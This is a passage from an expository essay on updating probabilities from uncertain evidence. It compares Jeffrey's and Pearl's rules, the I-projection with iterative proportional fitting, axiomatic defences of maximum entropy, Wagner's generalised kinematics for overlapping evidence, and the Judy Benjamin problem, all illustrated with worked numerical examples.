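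This answers Garber, but the juror still has to judge how strong each clue is when it arrives, and Wagner's theorem doesn't help with that. If the witness who described a woman talked beforehand to the witness who described a left-hander, their testimony overlaps, and the strength of each clue depends on whether the juror has already heard the other. The juror would then be wrong to assume equal Bayes factors in both orders.

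### A test result read in the dark

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a rule for uncertain evidence that takes the strength of the evidence as its input. The user imagines an extra event, such as "a glimpse like this one", states how probable it would be under each possibility, and conditions on it. Only the ratios of these probabilities matter, so the rule multiplies the odds by a Bayes factor. Repeated updates therefore give the same result in any order.

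Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, compares Pearl's rule with Jeffrey's on a medical test. One per cent of patients have a disease, and the test is positive for 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others, so 5.85 per cent of all results are positive. The probability of disease is about 0.154 after a positive result and 0.001 after a negative one. A doctor reads a result in poor light and is 80 per cent certain that it is positive.

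Jeffrey's rule treats 0.8 as the new probability of a positive result:

0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.123.

Pearl's rule treats the glimpse as four times as probable if the result was positive as if it was negative. The odds on a positive result were 0.0585 to 0.9415, and multiplying them by 4 gives a positive result a probability of 0.199. The probability of disease is then

0.199 × 0.154 + 0.801 × 0.001 = 0.031.

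Jeffrey's rule gives 12 per cent and Pearl's gives 3 per cent. Both calculations use the same probabilities of disease given each result, and they differ only in the probability that the result is positive, which is 0.8 under Jeffrey's rule and 0.2 under Pearl's. When the doctor is certain of the result, the rules give the same answer. Each rule can also be translated into the other, and Jacobs credits the translation to Chan and Darwiche. They described the rules as taking different inputs, with Jeffrey's using the effect of the evidence on the doctor's beliefs and Pearl's using only the strength of the evidence. If the glimpse really leaves the doctor 80 per cent sure that the result is positive, its Bayes factor is about 64, not 4.

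Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct one's opinion after a surprise and Pearl's to improve it with ordinary new evidence, but concedes that this guidance "remains vague". *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) criticises most earlier comparisons for avoiding the question of when each rule is appropriate. In this example, at least, one can ask whether the doctor, in giving the figure of 80 per cent, already allowed for about 94 per cent of results being negative. If so, the answer is 12 per cent. A doctor who only reported how the slip looked probably did not allow for this, in which case the answer is 3 per cent.

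### A trick light

Bayes factors separate the effect of the evidence from earlier beliefs about the event in question. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that beliefs about whether the evidence can be trusted also cause a problem for Jeffrey's rule. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* explains the argument with Sabeen, who sees a cube that looks red. Beforehand, she thinks it equally likely to be red or green. She gives normal lighting a probability of 0.9 and trick lighting, which can make a cube look any colour, 0.1. She regards colour and lighting as independent, because a coin toss settled the colour and a die roll settled the lighting. After seeing the cube, she looks up and notices a trick lamp.

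Suppose the look raises "red" to 0.905 and Sabeen applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and "green". The J-condition keeps the probability of a trick lamp at 0.1 given either colour, so colour and lighting stay independent. When she then notices the trick lamp, her probability for "red" stays at 0.905, although the look no longer supports it. If she had noticed the lamp first, her probability would have stayed at 0.5 after the look.

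Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg has used a partition on which the J-condition clearly fails. If the cube is green, its looking red strongly suggests trick lighting, so the probability of a trick lamp given "green" should have risen. Sabeen needs a partition that includes the lighting. Suppose that in normal light a cube of either colour looks its true colour 95 per cent of the time, and that under the trick lamp it looks red half the time whatever its colour.

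| | Before the look | After, by colour alone | After, by colour and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, normal light | 0.45 | 0.815 | 0.855 |
| Green, normal light | 0.45 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Red, trick lamp | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.05 |
| Green, trick lamp | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Both updates give "red" 0.905 and normal lighting 0.9. But with the finer partition, the probability of a trick lamp given "green" rises from 0.1 to 0.53. When Sabeen notices the lamp, her probability for "red" drops to 0.5, the same as if she had noticed the lamp first.

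Wagner's reply works for any doubt that Sabeen has in mind when she looks at the cube. The listener who heard crackle on the radio needed a larger partition for a similar reason, but could hear the crackle at the time, whereas Sabeen has to allow for a lamp she hasn't seen yet. Using a safer partition, such as whether the cube appears red, may not help. Gallow imagines Sabeen learning later that someone had slipped her a drug that makes her a poor judge of appearances. If she never considered such a drug, her partition doesn't account for it, and she has to reassess her opinion of the cube by judgement.

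## A table with new row and column totals: where distances disagree

The juror in the thief case dealt with the clues about handedness and sex one at a time. A juror may instead come away from the testimony with new opinions on both questions at once, and no record of what each witness contributed. In a table with handedness in the rows and sex in the columns, these opinions are the row and column totals. Many tables can have the same totals, and the measures of closeness that gave the same answer for the horse race give different ones here.

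### Totals that no table can have

Some row and column totals don't fit any table, and a person who holds them is incoherent. Theorem 4.1 of Diaconis and Zabell gives a test for two partitions, E and F, with new probabilities P* for the members of each. The new probabilities are coherent if and only if P*(A) + P*(B) is at most 1 whenever A is a union of members of E, B is a union of members of F, and A and B can't both happen.

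Suppose none of the suspects is a left-handed woman. A juror then can't give "left-handed" a probability of 0.8 and "woman" 0.7, because the two exclude each other and their probabilities can't total more than 1. Checking categories in pairs isn't always enough. Suppose every suspect is short, of medium height or tall, and all the young ones are tall. If a juror gives "short", "medium" and "young" 0.4 each, "young" totals only 0.8 with "short" and 0.8 with "medium". But "short or medium" has 0.8 and also excludes "young", so together they total 1.2.

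The condition is necessary because two events that exclude each other can't have a total probability above 1. Proving that it is sufficient is harder, and Diaconis and Zabell rely on a 1965 theorem by the mathematician Volker Strassen. Each row's probability has to be distributed among the columns through the possible cells. The condition means that no group of rows has more probability than the columns open to it can take. If every combination of row and column is possible, as with the four defendants, any totals meet the condition.

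### Filling in the cells by judgement

The juror started with probabilities of 0.1 for a (a left-handed woman), 0.2 for b (a left-handed man), 0.4 for c (a right-handed woman) and 0.3 for d (a right-handed man), and now gives "left-handed" and "woman" 0.5 each. If the juror now gives a the probability t, then b and c must each get 0.5 − t and d must get t. The new totals therefore leave one judgement to be made, the value of t. A table with five rows and five columns would leave sixteen.

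Diaconis and Zabell write that de Finetti's theory has no neat mathematical answer here, and that people have to think about their opinions and quantify them as best they can. The easiest way is to judge that handedness and sex are now independent, so that each cell is its row total times its column total. Every defendant then has probability 0.25, and Jeffrey's rule on the four cells gives the probabilities of other events, such as whether the thief had a key. Diaconis and Zabell consider this judgement reasonable in the way that exchangeability is, because the circumstances that justify it are common. But it doesn't suit this juror, who before the testimony gave the thief a 0.2 chance of being left-handed if a woman and a 0.4 chance if a man, and has heard nothing to remove that difference.

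In his thesis, Jeffrey recommended updating on one partition and then on the other, but with these priors neither order leaves both totals right.

The remaining option is for the juror to fill in the table by judgment, asking how likely the thief now is to be left-handed if she is a woman. If the answer is 0.35, t is 0.175, which completes the table.

The juror can also think about where the totals came from. Suppose some witnesses spoke only about handedness and others only about sex, and the two groups had nothing to do with each other. Their evidence then multiplies each cell by one factor for its row and one for its column. Such factors can't change the odds ratio, which is the odds on "left-handed" for a woman divided by the odds for a man:

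(P(a) × P(d)) / (P(b) × P(c)) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.375.

Every row factor and every column factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. The new table must therefore satisfy t²/(0.5 − t)² = 0.375, which makes t about 0.190. The juror has filled in the table by judging the evidence, without using any measure of distance.

This reasoning fails if one witness's evidence links the two questions. A report of seeing "either a left-handed woman or a right-handed man" raises the combined probability of a and d, so the odds ratio should rise.

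### Filling in the cells by formula

The mechanical method uses the I-projection. Exactly one exists, by Theorem 5.2, if some table with the new totals has a finite divergence from the prior. Two tables cannot tie for the smallest divergence, because the table halfway between them would also have the new totals and a smaller divergence. Its divergence would be smaller because the graph of u log u curves upwards everywhere.

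The proviso matters when the prior contains zeros. Suppose the juror had given a and d no chance. Totals of 0.8 for "left-handed" and 0.7 for "woman" are still coherent, but any table with those totals gives a at least 0.5. Every such table is infinitely far from the prior, so the formula has no answer. A juror working by introspection could reconsider whether to rule out a.

Iterative proportional fitting is the standard way to calculate the I-projection. It rescales each row to its new total, then each column to its new total, and repeats both steps.

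| Step | a | b | c | d | Left-handed (a or b) | Woman (a or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rows | 0.1667 | 0.3333 | 0.2857 | 0.2143 | 0.5 | 0.4524 |
| Columns | 0.1842 | 0.3043 | 0.3158 | 0.1957 | 0.4886 | 0.5 |
| Rows | 0.1885 | 0.3115 | 0.3087 | 0.1913 | 0.5 | 0.4972 |
| Columns | 0.1896 | 0.3098 | 0.3104 | 0.1902 | 0.4993 | 0.5 |
| Limit | 0.1899 | 0.3101 | 0.3101 | 0.1899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

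Each step disturbs the totals the previous step corrected, but the error shrinks to about a quarter of its size each time. The tables converge to the one the juror reached by thinking about separate witnesses, because rescaling rows and columns keeps the odds ratio at 0.375.

Diaconis and Zabell take the proof of convergence from Csiszár. Let R be the final table. Each step is a Jeffrey update, and R has the right totals on both partitions, so the divergence splits as it did in the proof of Theorem 3.1:

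I(R, table before) = I(R, table after) + I(table after, table before).

The divergence of R from the current table therefore falls at each step by exactly the size of the step. Here it starts at 0.0920, and the first three steps reduce it by 0.0872, 0.0046 and 0.0003.

Each step is a Jeffrey update, but the sequence doesn't describe a person learning, because the juror heard the testimony once and no new evidence prompts the later steps.

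The procedure predates this use. J. Kruithof published it in 1937 for calculating telephone traffic, and W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed it in 1940 for adjusting census tables. Deming and Stephan thought it minimised Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a different measure of closeness, until Stephan reported that it did not.

### Four tables for the same totals

Diaconis and Zabell's Example 5.1 starts with 1/4 in each cell of a two-by-two table and changes both the row and column totals to 1/3 and 2/3. In the trial, the four defendants are equally likely at first, and the juror then gives "left-handed" and "woman" probability 1/3 each. If a has probability t, then b and c each have 1/3 − t and d has 1/3 + t. Diaconis and Zabell compare the I-divergence with the variation distance. The other common measures give further answers.

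| Measure to minimise | a | b | c | d | Chance of "left-handed" given a woman | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation distance, squared differences | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| I-divergence | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.122 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Inverse I-divergence | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.463 | 0.39 | 1.46 |

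The I-projection is exactly 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. Handedness and sex were independent among the four defendants, with an odds ratio of 1, and they stay independent in the I-projection.

The variation distance from the old table is half the sum of |t − 1/4|, twice |t − 1/12|, and |t + 1/12|, which is smallest when t is the median of the four points 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and −1/12. This gives t = 1/12 and the table 1/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 5/12. It leaves b and c unchanged and moves 1/6 of the probability from a to d, while the I-projection moves 7/36. But a woman is now less likely than a man to be left-handed.

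The inverse I-divergence produces the opposite connection and preserves a sum instead of a product. For each cell, the ratio of old to new probability is the sum of a row term and a column term, so the ratios for a and d (1.92 and 0.54) have the same total as those for b and c (1.23 each).

The variation-distance table and the I-projection have similar I-divergences from the prior, 0.121 and 0.113 respectively. But the probability that a is the thief is more than 50% higher in the last row of the table than in the first.

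The right answer depends on what happened at the trial. If separate witnesses spoke about handedness and sex, the odds ratio should stay at 1 and the I-projection is correct. Suppose instead that the police have a blurred photograph that could show either a or d. A sharper print leads the juror to think d five times as probable as a, and gives no reason to change the probabilities of b and c. The probabilities of a, b, c and d become 1/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 5/12. The row and column totals are the same as before, but in this case the I-projection would be wrong.

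The inverse divergence suits problems in which the old figures are observed frequencies rather than someone's opinions. Suppose a random sample of 100 townspeople puts 25 in each cell of a table of car and dog ownership, and a census then shows that exactly a third of the town owns a car and a third owns a dog. Of the tables with these totals, the one with the smallest inverse divergence makes the sample most probable, so a statistician might well want it.

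### Deriving the measure from axioms

Diaconis and Zabell based their caution about maximum entropy on this example. Defenders of the method have tried to answer them by proving that only one measure satisfies certain reasonable requirements.

John Shore and Rodney Johnson published the best-known attempt in 1980. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list their axioms for the case without a prior, in which the user chooses the distribution of greatest entropy:

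- Uniqueness: the method gives a single answer.
- Permutation invariance: relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.
- Subset independence: for separate groups of outcomes, it makes no difference whether one works with the probabilities within each group or with the whole distribution.
- System independence: if two systems are independent and the information about each is separate, it makes no difference whether one treats them separately or jointly.
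- Maximality: without any information, the answer is the uniform distribution.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only the usual entropy, or the I-divergence when there is a prior, meets such requirements. They soon had to repair the proof. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation..."*, Johnson and Shore (1983) acknowledged that the axioms don't yield the principle for discrete distributions, and added an axiom that a prior which already agrees with the new information should stay unchanged.

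A more serious objection concerns system independence. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), Uffink argued that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or assume too much, and that a family of other rules meets the reasonable part of the requirements. Jizba and Korbel trace the problem to the step where Shore and Johnson's proof assumes that if the information about two systems is separate, their joint distribution is the product of the individual ones. But a lack of information about a connection between the systems does not show that there is none.

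In Example 5.1, treating handedness and sex separately gives each the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Treating them jointly gives the same totals in every row of the table above. To single out 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, we must also require each cell to be the product of its row and column totals.

According to the theorem that Jizba and Korbel credit to Uffink, the axioms without this demand allow any rule that maximises

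(sum over all outcomes x of Q(x)^q)^(1/(1 − q))

for some positive number q, with the usual entropy as the case where q approaches 1. In Example 5.1, the choice q = 2 gives the variation-distance table, q = 1/2 gives the Hellinger table, and values of q close to zero come as near as one likes to the inverse-divergence table. Very large values push a's probability towards zero. So the weaker axioms permit any probability for a between 0 and 0.130, and the disagreement that worried Diaconis and Zabell remains.

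Researchers still argue over the product demand. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, reviews a dispute in which Steve Pressé and colleagues held that the other entropies introduce biases the data don't warrant. The physicist Constantino Tsallis, who developed one of these entropies, doubted that their reading of the axioms suits systems with strong correlations. Korbel sides with Uffink on the narrower question of what the original axioms imply, and so does *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026), a paper on network models. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) disagrees, arguing that an axiom about independent systems does select the usual entropy when applied consistently. That axiom covers independent systems, so it helps only a juror who has already judged handedness and sex to be unconnected.

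Jizba and Korbel also describe a physical case in which maximizing the usual entropy implies a connection that may not exist. Two quantum particles can be in any of four joint states, and an experiment fixes only the difference between the probabilities of two of them, at, say, 0.45. Here the particles are entangled, meaning linked in a way that has no classical counterpart, exactly when one state has a probability above 1/2. Maximum entropy gives the four states probabilities of 0.526, 0.199, 0.199 and 0.076, which implies entanglement. But 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 and 0 also fit the data, and they don't imply entanglement. Neither do the probabilities given by the rule with q = 2, which are 0.475, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.025. This is a good reason to use that rule if a false report of entanglement would be harmful, but a weaker reason to believe the resulting probabilities, because the experiment doesn't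 rule out entanglement either.

The juror is in a better position than the physicist, because the starting table in Example 5.1 expresses an opinion. If the juror thought handedness and sex were unconnected among the suspects, and has heard nothing to connect them, it is fair to call the q = 2 table unwarrantedly biased. But if the juror entered 1/4 in all four cells for lack of anything better, there is no such opinion to preserve.

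### Taking the totals one at a time

Csiszár's *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (1991) gives a derivation that does not mention independent systems. It considers rules that take a prior and a set of linear constraints and return one distribution that meets them. Csiszár's *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008) restates the result in terms of four requirements. Two of them, regularity and locality, require, among other things, that the rule keep a prior that already meets the constraints, and that news about one group of outcomes not affect how probability divides within another group. Any rule that satisfies both must minimise some distance that sums contributions from the individual outcomes.

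Weak scaling requires that if the news changes only the total for two outcomes, they keep their old ratio, as B and C did in Whitworth's answer to the horse race. This condition narrows the choice to the f-divergences, and the squared-difference rule violates it.

Transitivity requires that, when later information includes earlier information, updating on the earlier part and then on the whole gives the same result as updating on the whole at once. Suppose the juror in Example 5.1 first learns only that the probability of "left-handed" has fallen to 1/3. Every f-divergence in the table leads to 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. The juror then learns both totals. Minimising the I-divergence from this new starting point gives a = 1/9, the same as before. Minimising the inverse divergence also gives a = 1/9, but it gave 0.130 when the juror learned both totals at once, so it violates transitivity.

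Transitivity restricts the choice to another family, the Bregman distances, which includes squared differences. The I-divergence is the only measure in both families, so the I-projection is the only rule that meets all four requirements. Strictly, Csiszár's theorem requires at least five outcomes, each with a positive probability, so it would apply to the trial only if there were another defendant.

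This is a stronger defence than Shore and Johnson's, since a person who updates mechanically has good reason to want an answer that doesn't depend on how the clerk divided the news. The statistician with the sample of townspeople has less reason to want it. After the first stage, the table no longer records the sample size, so the statistician wouldn't treat it as fresh data.

But Csiszár's theorem compares only rules whose answer is determined by the prior and the constraints. The juror who heard separate witnesses and the juror who saw the sharper photograph started with the same table and ended with the same totals, yet the probability of a should be 1/9 in one case and 1/12 in the other. Such a rule cannot give both answers unless someone adds a constraint about the photograph.

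## A misheard phrase: evidence that supports overlapping possibilities

The juror in the trial had exact new totals for handedness and sex, but some evidence is too vague to provide such totals. Wagner (1992), in *Generalized probability kinematics*, uses the example of a linguist who meets a native of a foreign country and wonders about the stranger's religion and region. Based on population statistics, the linguist initially assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a Catholic northerner, 0.3 to a Catholic southerner, 0.4 to a Protestant northerner and 0.1 to a Protestant southerner.

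The stranger then says something the linguist doesn't quite catch. Four phrases of the country sound alike, and after some thought the linguist gives each a probability:

| Phrase | Who might say it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A traditional Catholic piety | Catholics | 0.4 |
| A rude name for Protestants | Catholics | 0.3 |
| A harmless southern expression | Southerners | 0.2 |
| Slang used all over the country | Anyone | 0.1 |

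So the evidence gives weight 0.7 to "Catholic", 0.2 to "southerner", and 0.1 to the group of all possible speakers. Jeffrey's rule needs a partition, and these groups don't form one, because a Catholic southerner belongs to all three. The new probability of "Catholic" isn't 0.7 either, since a Catholic may also have used the southern expression or the slang.

### From weights to bounds

Wagner builds on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster. Let m(E) be the total probability of the phrases that point to exactly the group E. An event A must then have a probability of at least

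b(A) = sum of m(E) over every group E that lies entirely inside A,

because each of those phrases guarantees A.

"Catholic" therefore has a probability of at least 0.7 and "southerner" at least 0.2. "Catholic or southerner" has a probability of at least 0.9, because only the slang could come from anyone else. The probability that the stranger is a Protestant northerner is therefore at most 0.1. The probability that the stranger is a Catholic southerner could be anything from 0 to 1, because every phrase is compatible with that and no phrase guarantees it.

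Wagner's *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* reports that the distributions meeting the bounds are exactly those one can get by dividing each phrase's probability, in any way, among the people who might have said it.

### Wagner's answer

To choose one of these distributions, the linguist must judge how to divide each phrase's probability. Wagner considers a linguist who judges that a phrase only rules out the people who wouldn't say it. If the stranger said one of the two Catholic phrases, for example, the probability that he is a northerner is the old probability given "Catholic", 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

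The new probabilities follow at once. The phrase pointed to exactly one group, so the probability of A is the sum, over the groups, of the probability that the phrase pointed to E times the probability of A given that it did. The first of these numbers is m(E). By the linguist's judgement, the other is P(A | E). Therefore

P*(A) = sum of m(E) × P(A | E) over all the groups E.

| | Catholic northerner | Catholic southerner | Protestant northerner | Protestant southerner |
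|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Catholic phrases (0.7) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| From the southern expression (0.2) | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| From the slang (0.1) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| New probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

If the groups don't overlap, the linguist's judgement is the J-condition and the formula is Jeffrey's rule.

Like the J-condition, the judgement can be wrong. It amounts to assuming that everyone who might say a phrase is equally likely to say it. Suppose the linguist knows that northern Catholics use both Catholic phrases twice as often as southern ones. Given a Catholic phrase, the odds on a northerner are then 4 to 3 instead of 2 to 3, and the four new probabilities are 0.42, 0.48, 0.04 and 0.06. *Maximum Entropy and Probability Kinematics Constrained by Conditionals* (Lukits, 2015), the reply to Wagner discussed below, doesn't dispute the formula.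 Lukits's later dissertation, *Information theory and partial belief reasoning*, defends the broader view behind that reply. The northern Catholics illustrate the kind of general point Yablo (2026) makes in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, that someone who learns that E is true may also change their mind about how it came to be true, and should not then keep the old probabilities given E.

### The closest distribution within the bounds

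A mechanical updater takes the bounds as constraints and looks for the distribution that satisfies them with the smallest I-divergence from the prior. The prior violates two of the bounds because it gives "Catholic" 0.5 and "Catholic or southerner" 0.6.

The bound that fails by more requires the probability of a Protestant northerner to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 or less, and going below 0.1 would only move the distribution further from the prior. Fixing this probability at 0.1 gives the same problem as the horse race, so we get the closest distribution by multiplying the other three probabilities by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The result is 0.30 for a Catholic northerner, 0.45 for a Catholic southerner, 0.10 for a Protestant northerner and 0.15 for a Protestant southerner. "Catholic" now has 0.75 and "southerner" 0.60, so all the other bounds hold, and no distribution within the bounds can be closer to the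 prior.

| | Catholic northerner | Catholic southerner | Protestant northerner | Protestant southerner | I-divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wagner's rule | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.415 |
| Minimum divergence | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.226 |

Here, unlike in the juror's table, the disagreement depends little on the choice of distance. The inverse divergence and the Hellinger distance also give 0.30, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.15, because only one bound affects the result.

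That is also the problem with the answer. The linguist could have given the Catholic phrases any total weight between 0.3 and 0.75, and the closest distribution would have been the same as long as the slang kept 0.1. It therefore makes no difference whether the phrase sounded mostly Catholic or mostly southern. Under Wagner's rule, by contrast, changing the weights to 0.3 for the Catholic phrases and 0.6 for the southern expression lowers the probability of a Catholic from 0.90 to 0.80.

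A linguist who keeps the weights in the first table and adopts the closest distribution must also accept two odd conclusions about the phrases or be incoherent. Only the slang could have come from a Protestant northerner, and both have probability 0.1. The linguist must therefore be certain that anyone who used the slang is a Protestant northerner, even though the slang is common to the whole country. The 0.15 for a Protestant southerner must then come entirely from the southern expression, which has probability 0.2. A stranger who used that expression is therefore 75 per cent likely to be Protestant, although only a quarter of southerners are.

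### Was the agreement a fluke?

Wagner thinks the example shows decisively that Jeffrey's rule should not be treated as a special case of minimum divergence. The natural generalisation of Jeffrey's rule does not minimise the divergence, so Wagner considers it "simply a fluke" that the two methods agree on an ordinary partition.

"Fluke" is too strong as a description of the mathematics, because the proof used for the horse race holds for every partition. When the groups overlap, the weights leave open more than the proportions inside each group. For example, they don't determine how much of the probability of a Catholic southerner comes from each phrase. Minimizing the divergence settles these questions in whatever way keeps the four totals near the prior.

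Wagner's argument about justification is stronger. The mechanical method doesn't use the linguist's judgement, and where that judgement conflicts with the minimum-divergence result, as it does here, the method gives the minimum-divergence result. But the example has force only against someone who accepts the judgement. A linguist who rejects it has no reason to accept 0.60 for a Catholic southerner either.

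Wagner makes the same demand of his own formulas. Lower bounds needn't come from a list of phrases. Suppose a speaker uses one of three dialects, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the linguist learns only that every pair of dialects has a total probability of at least 0.4. One can still work backwards from these bounds to weights, but each pair gets 0.4, so the weight on all three together must be −0.2 to make the total 1. Wagner's formula still produces a valid distribution that respects the bounds, about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. But the prior already respected them, and the linguist has learned nothing that gives a reason to change it. The mechanical method does better here because it leaves the prior alone. Wagner grants that in such cases, without a judgement to warrant it, his formula is only a formal generalisation.

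In 1981, Glenn Shafer derived Jeffrey's rule another way. He showed that one can choose a set of weights that gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule when combined with the prior by Dempster's rule for pooling independent evidence. Diaconis and Zabell object that the upper and lower probabilities in Dempster's rule lack a clear practical meaning, and Wagner objects that the derivation hides the judgement about conditional probabilities.

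### Lukits's larger table

Lukits defends minimum divergence by applying it to what the stranger says as well as to the four kinds of stranger. His linguist has a table with the four kinds in the columns and the phrases in the rows. A fifth row covers everything else the stranger might have done, such as asking where the nearest bathroom is or saying nothing. Before the stranger speaks, this row is by far the most likely. Some combinations, such as a Protestant uttering the Catholic piety, have probability zero.

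The linguist knows the column totals, which are the prior, but not the individual cells, so Lukits fills them in by maximum entropy. After the stranger speaks, the row totals become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The phrases form a partition, so minimising the I-divergence over the whole table is the same as using Jeffrey's rule on the rows. The new column totals are 0.30, 0.60, 0.04 and 0.06, which match Wagner's.

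The match comes from how maximum entropy fills the cells. In each column, it gives equal probability to those of the four phrases that a person of that kind could say. If the fifth row holds nearly all the probability, each phrase has about the same small probability of coming from anyone who might use it. Hearing a phrase then rules out some people and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, as Wagner's judgement requires.

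Lukits says that the probability of the fifth row cancels out, but this is true only in the limit as that probability approaches 1. If the linguist had given the row 0.99, the result would agree with Wagner's to two decimal places. At 0.5 the result would be 0.33, 0.54, 0.05 and 0.08, and without the fifth row it would be 0.34, 0.50, 0.07 and 0.09. These differ from Wagner's because a Protestant northerner who has to say one of the four phrases can only use the slang, while a Catholic southerner can choose among all four, so the slang becomes evidence for a Protestant northerner. Lukits's own story makes the fifth row very likely, so the discrepancy is tiny in the case he intends.

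Lukits's reply changes the input. Wagner minimised over four possibilities, subject to bounds. Lukits minimises over a table of phrases and people, subject to exact probabilities for the phrases, and starts from a joint prior that Wagner's linguist didn't have. Both calculations are correct, and the minimum for Wagner's problem is still 0.30, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.15. Lukits argues that a supporter of maximum entropy wouldn't set up the problem as Wagner did, because people who attend to a question have definite prior probabilities for it.

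This is a good answer to the charge that minimum divergence must go wrong whenever evidence supports overlapping groups, but a weaker one to the complaint about mechanical updating. The entropy step now replaces the linguist's judgement, whether or not the linguist agrees with the result. A linguist who knows that northern Catholics favour the Catholic phrases would get 0.30 for a Catholic northerner instead of 0.42, unless they added that knowledge before filling in the table.

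The reply also requires more of the linguist. Lukits's dissertation holds that entropy methods are defensible only for people whose opinions are exact numbers, and many Bayesians allow opinions to be indefinite. Lukits concedes that someone who combined indefinite opinions with maximum entropy would still have to answer Wagner's example. The linguist would also have to choose a larger space, and Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, notes that there are infinitely many ways to extend a space of possibilities and no standard one. The linguist could have listed ten things the stranger might have said instead of four and a remainder, or included the tone of voice. Wagner's rule needs only the weights and the judgement, not the probability that a stranger would say such a thing.

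## Judy Benjamin: learning a conditional probability

The linguist's evidence supplied weights for several groups of speakers, but some evidence supplies only the probability of one thing given another. Van Fraassen based his 1981 challenge to Williams on such a case, in a story inspired by the film *Private Benjamin*.

Judy Benjamin's patrol, on the Blue side in a war game, is lost. The area is split into Blue and Red territory, and each territory is split into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of these four areas. She reaches her base by radio and describes what she remembers of the patrol's movements. The duty officer replies that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area. Then the radio gives out. What probability should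 Judy now give to being in Blue territory?

Judy can't condition on one of the quadrants, because the officer has ruled none of them out. She can't apply Jeffrey's rule yet either, because it needs new probabilities on a partition and the officer gave only a ratio of 3 to 1 between the two Red quadrants. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen proves that any rule that uses only the prior and the constraint, and that treats equivalent problems alike, must first assign new probabilities to the regions that the constraint distinguishes and then apply Jeffrey's rule to them. Here the regions are Blue, Red headquarters and Red Second Company, so once Judy has a probability for Blue, the ratio fixes the other two and Jeffrey's rule gives the rest.

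### What the I-projection gives

Let x be the new probability of Blue. The Red headquarters area then has 3/4 of the remaining 1 − x, and the Red Second Company area has 1/4 of it. The I-divergence splits as it did for the horse race:

I(Q,P) = [x log(x/0.5) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/0.5)] + (1 − x) × K,

where K is the I-divergence of the new split of Red, 3/4 and 1/4, from the old split, 1/2 and 1/2:

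K = 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) = 0.131.

The bracket is zero at x = 1/2 and positive elsewhere. The other term falls as x rises, because changing the split inside Red adds to the divergence only in proportion to the new probability of Red. Starting from x = 1/2, moving a little probability from Red to Blue therefore lowers the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(x/(1 − x)) = K, so the odds on Blue are exp(K), or about 1.14 to 1. Blue rises to 0.533, and the two Red quadrants get 0.351 and 0.117. The divergence is then 0.0633, only slightly less than the 0.0654 it would be if Blue stayed at 1/2.

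K is positive whenever the officer's split of Red differs from Judy's, so Blue rises for any stated odds except even ones.

| Odds for the headquarters area, if in Red | K | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.131 | 0.533 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.316 | 0.578 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| Certain | 0.693 | 0.667 |

Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the Red Second Company area would raise the probability of Blue by exactly as much, so the rise is not explained by van Fraassen's joke that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was leading Judy into "wishful thinking". Grove and Halpern consider a case where Judy knows beforehand that the officer will name some uneven odds. She could then raise her probability of Blue before hearing them. The same difficulty arises in the case of the die.

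### One half or two thirds

Van Fraassen first put the question to a seminar in 1980 and then to many other audiences. Their unreflective answer was overwhelmingly that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2, which leaves 3/8 for the Red headquarters area and 1/8 for the Red Second Company area. The officer spoke only about what holds if Judy is in Red, and this seems to have no bearing on whether she is there.

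Peter Williams found a difficulty with this answer. If the officer had named a probability of 1 instead of 3/4, he would in effect have told Judy that she was not in the Red Second Company area. She could then condition on that, which removes one quadrant and gives Blue 2/3. So it can't be a general rule that Blue stays at 1/2. With an exception for certainty, the answer would jump from 1/2 to 2/3 between odds of a billion to one and certainty. Van Fraassen, who had presented the rise in Blue's probability as a problem for the I-projection, added in a footnote that Williams's point might begin to justify it, provided someone could show that the answer ought to vary continuously.

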